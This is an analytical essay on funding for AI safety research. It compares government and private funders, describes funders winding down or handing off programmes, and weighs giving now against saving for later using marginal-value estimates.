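Governments are often slow to fund research. NSF took a year to agree a call for proposals, whereas Coefficient confirmed the Resolution grant in six weeks. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to first awards, which is respectable for any funder handling 800 applications. The longer delay comes earlier, while an agency secures the money. A public programme that starts from nothing in 2027 may not pay its first researcher until 2029, so persuading governments to pay suits donors who expect the problem to last.

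A change of government can redirect public money without cutting it. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name, and officials said the new name reflected a focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head. The White House's 2027 request for CAISI includes $5 million for research and evaluations that would also promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". A donor who helped secure that money might not consider the work it funds to be safety work.

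Congress can protect a budget from a hostile president. It gave NSF $8.8 billion for 2026 after the administration had asked for a 57% cut (FedScoop, *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). The administration has now asked for $4 billion for 2027. Legislators also have their own priorities. In its guidance for NSF, the House asks for more AI workforce training and encourages research on AI's effects on society, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science groups. Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still choose a weak director and ignore the centre's findings.

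Private funding can also disappear. Good Ventures stopped funding several areas in 2024, and the Future Fund's grants ended when FTX collapsed. Researchers are best protected if they have both government and private funders, preferably in more than one country.

Officials do fund some unorthodox research, though the complaint that they avoid it fits much of NSF's list. The Alignment Project took some risks that are unusual for a public programme. It is paying LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to develop an AI system with as little agency as possible. It also funds economists who study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford project on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. These choices depended on who wrote the call for proposals and who chose the reviewers, and a donor can sometimes influence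 both.

Governments are unlikely to pay for work that criticises them, such as an investigation into why a government's own institute stopped publishing, or into whether ministers ignored a warning because they wanted a lab's investment. Research councils that are independent of ministers might fund an academic study of such questions years later. Donors should expect to keep paying for this work however much public money they attract.

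### When donors hire the government's experts

Donors can also weaken the institutes they want governments to support. AISI recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but later lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several colleagues to Resolution, which is donor-funded. It's unclear whether their departure affected the decision about the Alignment Project's second round, but AISI can't quickly replace that team, even with the extra £120 million from the October budget.

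CAISI is in a worse position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July that the government struggles to hire people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He was talking about companies, and no one has a good count of how many officials leave for nonprofits. Project Tailwind's encouragement to pay competitive salaries will probably lead more officials to do so.

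A move from government to a nonprofit isn't always a loss. Irving can now criticise labs and ministers more freely than a civil servant could, and Resolution's results will be available to AISI. An official who leaves because the institute won't let her publish might join a lab if she couldn't join a nonprofit.

Still, a donor should subtract what the institute loses from what the new group gains. If a researcher would do 80% as much good at AISI as at a nonprofit, hiring her away adds only 20% of the good she would do at the nonprofit, minus whatever is lost if a project stalls when she leaves. Grantees could reduce that loss by agreeing on start dates that let people finish their work.

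Donor-funded groups could also help their staff work in government temporarily. Kratsios wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty", and a nonprofit could make that easier by promising to keep a researcher's job open for two years. The donor could pay for a temporary replacement. A few experienced testers might help CAISI more than a larger budget it can't use to hire anyone.

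## Leaving the field, or keeping the money for later

When donors are hiring experts away from governments, some donors should ask whether AI safety still needs their money. A donor with doubts can stop making grants, hand the work to another organization, give less, or save the money for later AI safety work. These choices affect grantees very differently.

A funder can hand over a grant program almost unnoticed. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving passed its career-change grants to BlueDot, along with money to support them, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient took up to six weeks to decide on applications, according to the bulletin's summer edition, and BlueDot now takes 12 days on average.

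The Long-Term Future Fund, which had backed individual researchers since 2017, shut down. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers were stepping back, and that closing it seemed right because donors had trusted those particular people. The fund is spending about $3.7 million as it winds down, a quarter of it on a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

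The fund had shrunk long before it closed. It made 100–200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025. Shrinking quietly can do more harm than closing, because researchers keep applying and other donors assume somebody is covering the area. Saving money for later has a similar drawback, because a grantee can't hire anyone with money a donor only intends to give.

### The case for leaving

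The first donors to AI safety gave largely because almost nobody else would. Donors who choose a cause because it is neglected lose that reason once others fund it. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI. Once the strongest groups have budgets like these, additional donations tend to go to weaker projects, or to good ones that can't spend the money yet.

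Donors could instead use the same money to save lives with some confidence. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) estimates that a little over $1 billion given to GiveWell's recommendations over a decade saved more than 100,000 people, or about 100 for each $1 million. Nobody can produce a similar estimate for a grant to study deceptive models, and some safety work may do harm by helping labs move faster.

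The comparison looks different to a donor willing to reason about very small probabilities. To match 100 lives, $1 million of AI safety grants would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by one in 80 million. The grants might do that even in a crowded field, but it may be impossible to tell a benefit that small from no benefit, or from a small harm. A donor who thinks nobody can tell has a good reason to prefer global health, and had the same reason when AI safety was neglected.

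Global health is also receiving more money. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient is giving GiveWell $1 billion for 2026, which it calls a one-off surge. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post by somebody involved in another global health fund, notes that GiveWell lowered its funding threshold this year from eight times its benchmark to six. A grant that only just meets the threshold therefore does about three-quarters as much good as before.

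For a rough comparison with global health, suppose that doubling a field's funding halves the value of the next dollar. Manifund's figures add up to about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, so the next dollar would now do about 31% as much good as it did in 2025, compared with 75% in global health. Staying in AI safety would then make sense only if its marginal dollar looked about two and a half times as good as GiveWell's in 2025. The halving rule is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the researchers and projects that have appeared since.

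Biosecurity funding has grown quickly from a much smaller base. Coefficient gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by early September 2026. A donor who moved to biosecurity would still address part of the danger from AI, but governments fund that field too, so the donor would still have to look for gaps.

### Is AI safety still underfunded?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety was "profoundly underfunded". Among other things, it said that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large and that outside donors could achieve 2–5 times as much per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants did.

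The climate comparison is out of date. If climate giving is still $9–15 billion a year, as it was in 2023, it is now only five to eight times the expected total for AI safety. Even a ratio of 20 would be weak evidence that AI safety is short of money, because cutting the world's emissions costs far more than testing models.

A count of the good projects that go unfunded would be more useful. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million of grants, more than twice the top of its estimate. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones". This suggests that worthwhile projects remain unfunded, but funders also spend more when they have more money. Moskovitz joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round as a second funder and is paying for nearly half of it. In December 2025 Coefficient said that Good Ventures' available assets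 had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023 and that it wanted to give faster.

The 2–5 times claim is harder to check because it compares outside grants with Good Ventures' marginal grants, and the multiple can stay the same while both get worse. Under the halving rule, a grant 2–5 times as good as this year's marginal grant would do 0.6 to 1.5 times as much good as last year's marginal grant.

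Some of the reasons behind the claim have also weakened. Coefficient's share of the money has fallen from over 70% to a little over half. Coefficient said European policy groups needed European donors, and there are now more of those donors. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes none from major AI companies or their staff, and hopes to raise about $100 million this year. A German investor, Jan Beckers, has committed €50 million over three to seven years. Manifund lists no obviously comparable fund for conservative policy groups in America, so the multiple may still hold for them.

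Coefficient made the claim while looking for partners, and its interest in finding them has grown. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its partnerships team grew from two people to ten and that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. This doesn't make the claim false, and Good Ventures is backing the field with its own money. But a prospective donor should ask to see the grants that Coefficient recommended to outsiders last year, and what happened to those that no outsider took. If Good Ventures paid for most of the grants that outsiders passed up, the outside donors added little to what the field would have received anyway.

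AI safety as a whole no longer looks severely underfunded. A new donor can still give effectively in parts of the field, but probably not by funding the best-known research groups.

### How Open Philanthropy left criminal justice

Open Philanthropy's exit from American criminal justice reform is one example of how a large funder can leave a field. In November 2021 it turned its programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact. Robinson and Berger (2021) wrote in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that other donors had followed its work and the cause was still "broadly underfunded". Open Philanthropy left because it thought GiveWell's charities did more good per dollar.

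Open Philanthropy had given more than $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year. It gave Just Impact, a new organisation, about $50 million to last three and a half years, or about $14 million a year. The two people who had run the programme, Chloe Cockburn and Jesse Rothman, moved to Just Impact and kept their relationships with grantees. Open Philanthropy did not rule out giving more later.

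Other donors promised $39 million at the launch. If that money covered the same period, Just Impact had slightly more to spend each year than the old programme. But $30 million of it came from one anonymous donor, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021). Some of the $39 million might have come even if Open Philanthropy had stayed. The old programme had given or advised on more than $250 million of grants, so other donors had apparently already put in around $120 million.

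Just Impact survived, but it's unknown whether other donors replaced Open Philanthropy's seed money, which was due to run out around May 2025. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles political donors and nonprofits, still lists Cockburn as the head of Just Impact and credits its fund with advising on over $250 million of grants. That matches the figure for the old programme when Just Impact launched, so it isn't evidence of growth.

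The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, moved its own justice work into a separate body around the same time. Inside Philanthropy's *CZI's Justice Reform Spinoff Has Ambitious Goals* called the two stories "remarkably similar". When a field depends on a few technology fortunes, several of its main funders can reorganize their giving at once.

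Just Impact received about 2.3 times what Open Philanthropy had been spending in an average year. On the same terms, and at this year's rate of spending, Coefficient would need to hand over about $2.3 billion to leave AI safety. A smaller donor could do the same for a single programme. For example, a donor who gives $2 million a year to train policy researchers might transfer the programme and its staff to a university, along with $4.6 million, and start looking for other funders a year before leaving.

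### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

Donors who plan to stay in the field still have to choose when to give. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman argued that if a lot of money will reach a charity next year, a dollar is worth more to it this year. Transformer recounts that he expected gifts from Anthropic's staff to change what his preferred charities lacked. Kaufman runs a project at a biosecurity nonprofit, so he has an interest in early giving, but he also followed his own advice. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he writes that he and his wife had given half their income since 2014 and drew on savings to give 81% in 2025.

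The first part of Kaufman's forecast has come true without Anthropic's staff. AI safety funding has more than tripled in a year, mostly because existing donors gave more. A 2025 gift therefore went to a field with much less money than it has today, and anyone who starts acting on his argument now is too late to give before that increase.

The next jump depends on how much of Anthropic's wealth goes to AI safety. If a tenth of the notional $250 billion arrived over ten years, on top of today's giving, the field would have about 2.4 times as much each year. Under the halving rule, a dollar given now would do 2.4 times as much good as one given then. If only a hundredth arrived, a dollar given now would do 14% more good, and a year of ordinary investment returns could offset about half of that advantage.

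No one knows which is closer. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger how large Coefficient might become, and Berger said "we have basically no idea". Even a donor's own announcement is a poor guide. The Navigation Fund once said it would give AI safety $20 million a year, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened.

Early money can also help an organisation use later money. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant to the programme that became MATS, for $250,000. The programme was then a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. Without several years to grow, MATS could not have used a large grant in 2026. Coefficient picked this example because it worked, but most organisations need time to grow, since they can't hire and train 50 people in a month.

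Another reason for donors not to wait is that transformative AI, which would change society and the economy on a very large scale, may arrive soon. Coefficient's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks it may arrive within a few years, though she expects most of the work she funds to be worthwhile even if it takes longer. Berger wrote in March that people who expected it soon had been more accurate than he had. He also warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but six months later it was on course to more than double. If the largest funder can't predict its own giving six months ahead, other donors shouldn't base a detailed schedule on what it will do in 2029.

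### Waiting for people, or for machines

A donor might wait because too few people can choose good grants or use the money well. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking. This year's expected giving works out to $31–62 million for each of them. In a job advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient expects a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year. It says the money will usually sit in an account if nobody takes the job, so some donors are saving without having decided to.

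Speeding up decisions only partly solves this. Most Coefficient grants now need approval from one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient approved a $10 million grant to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute 12 days after their first conversation. Faster approval helps good projects but gives grantmakers less time to spot bad ones. A donor who can't find anyone to examine a large proposal properly may do better to wait six months.

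Donors might also wait because research could be automated. If AI agents can eventually do most safety research, a donor could buy large amounts of it without first finding hundreds of researchers. Todd wrote in late 2024 that scalable alignment work might later be able to use large sums and offer better opportunities than those available at the time. Agents have already found better fixes than humans suggested for some well-measured faults in small models.

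AI agents doing safety research would still need people to supervise them, and a donor can't build an experienced team quickly. The labs would probably have the best agents first. Other donors would see the same opportunity, and those with AI shares might have far more money to spend on it. A donor saving for automated research should therefore spend part of the money now on the people who would direct it.

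### What the choice depends on

Waiting works out differently depending on whether transformative AI arrives soon and whether AI wealth lasts. The table compares $1 saved until late 2029 with $1 given now, which counts as 1. The inputs are invented:

- Ordinary shares and bonds grow by 20%. AI shares double if AI wealth lasts and lose 75% if it collapses.
- Total giving to AI safety rises to four times today's level if AI wealth lasts and falls to half if it collapses. The halving rule applies.
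- If transformative AI has arrived, there is a 50% chance that grants can no longer help. If they still can, automated research makes each dollar go three times as far.

| By late 2029 | Saved in ordinary shares and bonds | Kept in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI has arrived, AI wealth has lasted | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Transformative AI has arrived, AI wealth has collapsed | 3.60 | 0.75 |
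| No transformative AI, AI wealth has lasted | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| No transformative AI, AI wealth has collapsed | 2.40 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, whether other donors' money lasts matters more than when transformative AI arrives. An early arrival makes some grants too late but others more productive, and the two effects partly cancel. Raising the chance of being too late to 80% multiplies the first two rows by 0.4, which makes giving now look better. In the first row, money saved in ordinary investments beats giving now only if automated research makes each dollar more than about seven times as productive. For AI shares, the threshold is four times.

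Saving in ordinary investments pays off if AI wealth collapses, because the donor would have money when few others did. It beats giving now if the chance of a collapse is above 17% with transformative AI, or above 33% without it. Keeping AI shares does worse than giving now in every row, because the shares are worth most when the field already has plenty of money and least when it needs more. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes Coefficient as saying that much of its expected future funding depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets".

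A reserve is also less useful if many other donors keep one, since the field would then have more money after a crash. Most large funders currently seem to be speeding up their giving.

### Large donors

A donor with hundreds of millions of dollars can't give it all away this year without the last grants doing less good. The donor could instead promise a good organisation five years of funding and pay a share each year. The organisation could start hiring immediately, and the donor could stop paying if the work turned out badly. The promised money should be kept in ordinary investments, or the donor will be least able to keep the promise when the organisation most needs the money.

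The donor could keep part of the rest as a reserve in case AI wealth collapses. They should write down in advance what would trigger spending, such as a 50% fall in total giving to the field, because people who have saved for a crisis often put off spending when one comes, in case a worse one follows.

Large donors can also pay for more grantmakers. If one costs $400,000 a year (a guess), five would cost $2 million and could direct $150 million at the pace Coefficient expects. They would be more useful outside Coefficient, where they could fund projects it has overlooked. EA Funds is trying this on a small scale with the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time grantmaker and aims to build organisations before the new money arrives.

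### Small donors

A donor giving $5,000 can leave AI safety without harming the field, and has fewer easy ways to stay than a year ago. Besides the Long-Term Future Fund, small donors are losing Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says its AI safety recommendations are changing as a result. The Transformative AI Fund takes small gifts, but none of its grants were public by 1 November. Coefficient is looking for donors who give at least $250,000 a year.

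Good projects that need only small sums still go unfunded. In July 2026 a new scheme, grantmaking.ai, divided $1 million among 33 of its 581 applicants, an average of about $30,000 each. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects. If all 33 winners were among those, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million. Small donors can find similar proposals on Manifund, where applications and grants are public. If the work is in a field they know, they can judge some of these proposals as well as a busy professional can.

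Twenty hours of reading is a lot of time to spend on a $2,000 gift. Donors who don't enjoy it can reasonably give to GiveWell, whose recommendations are still good at the lower threshold. Those who care most about AI could give to a candidate's campaign, where the contribution limit is the same for them as for a billionaire.

Small donors have less reason than large ones to save for a crash. Their dollars would be worth just as much, but a donor with $5,000 in a savings account may spend it on a home repair before 2029. A donor-advised fund would prevent that, but the donor would still have to notice when the field was short of money and find a group that could use a few thousand dollars quickly.
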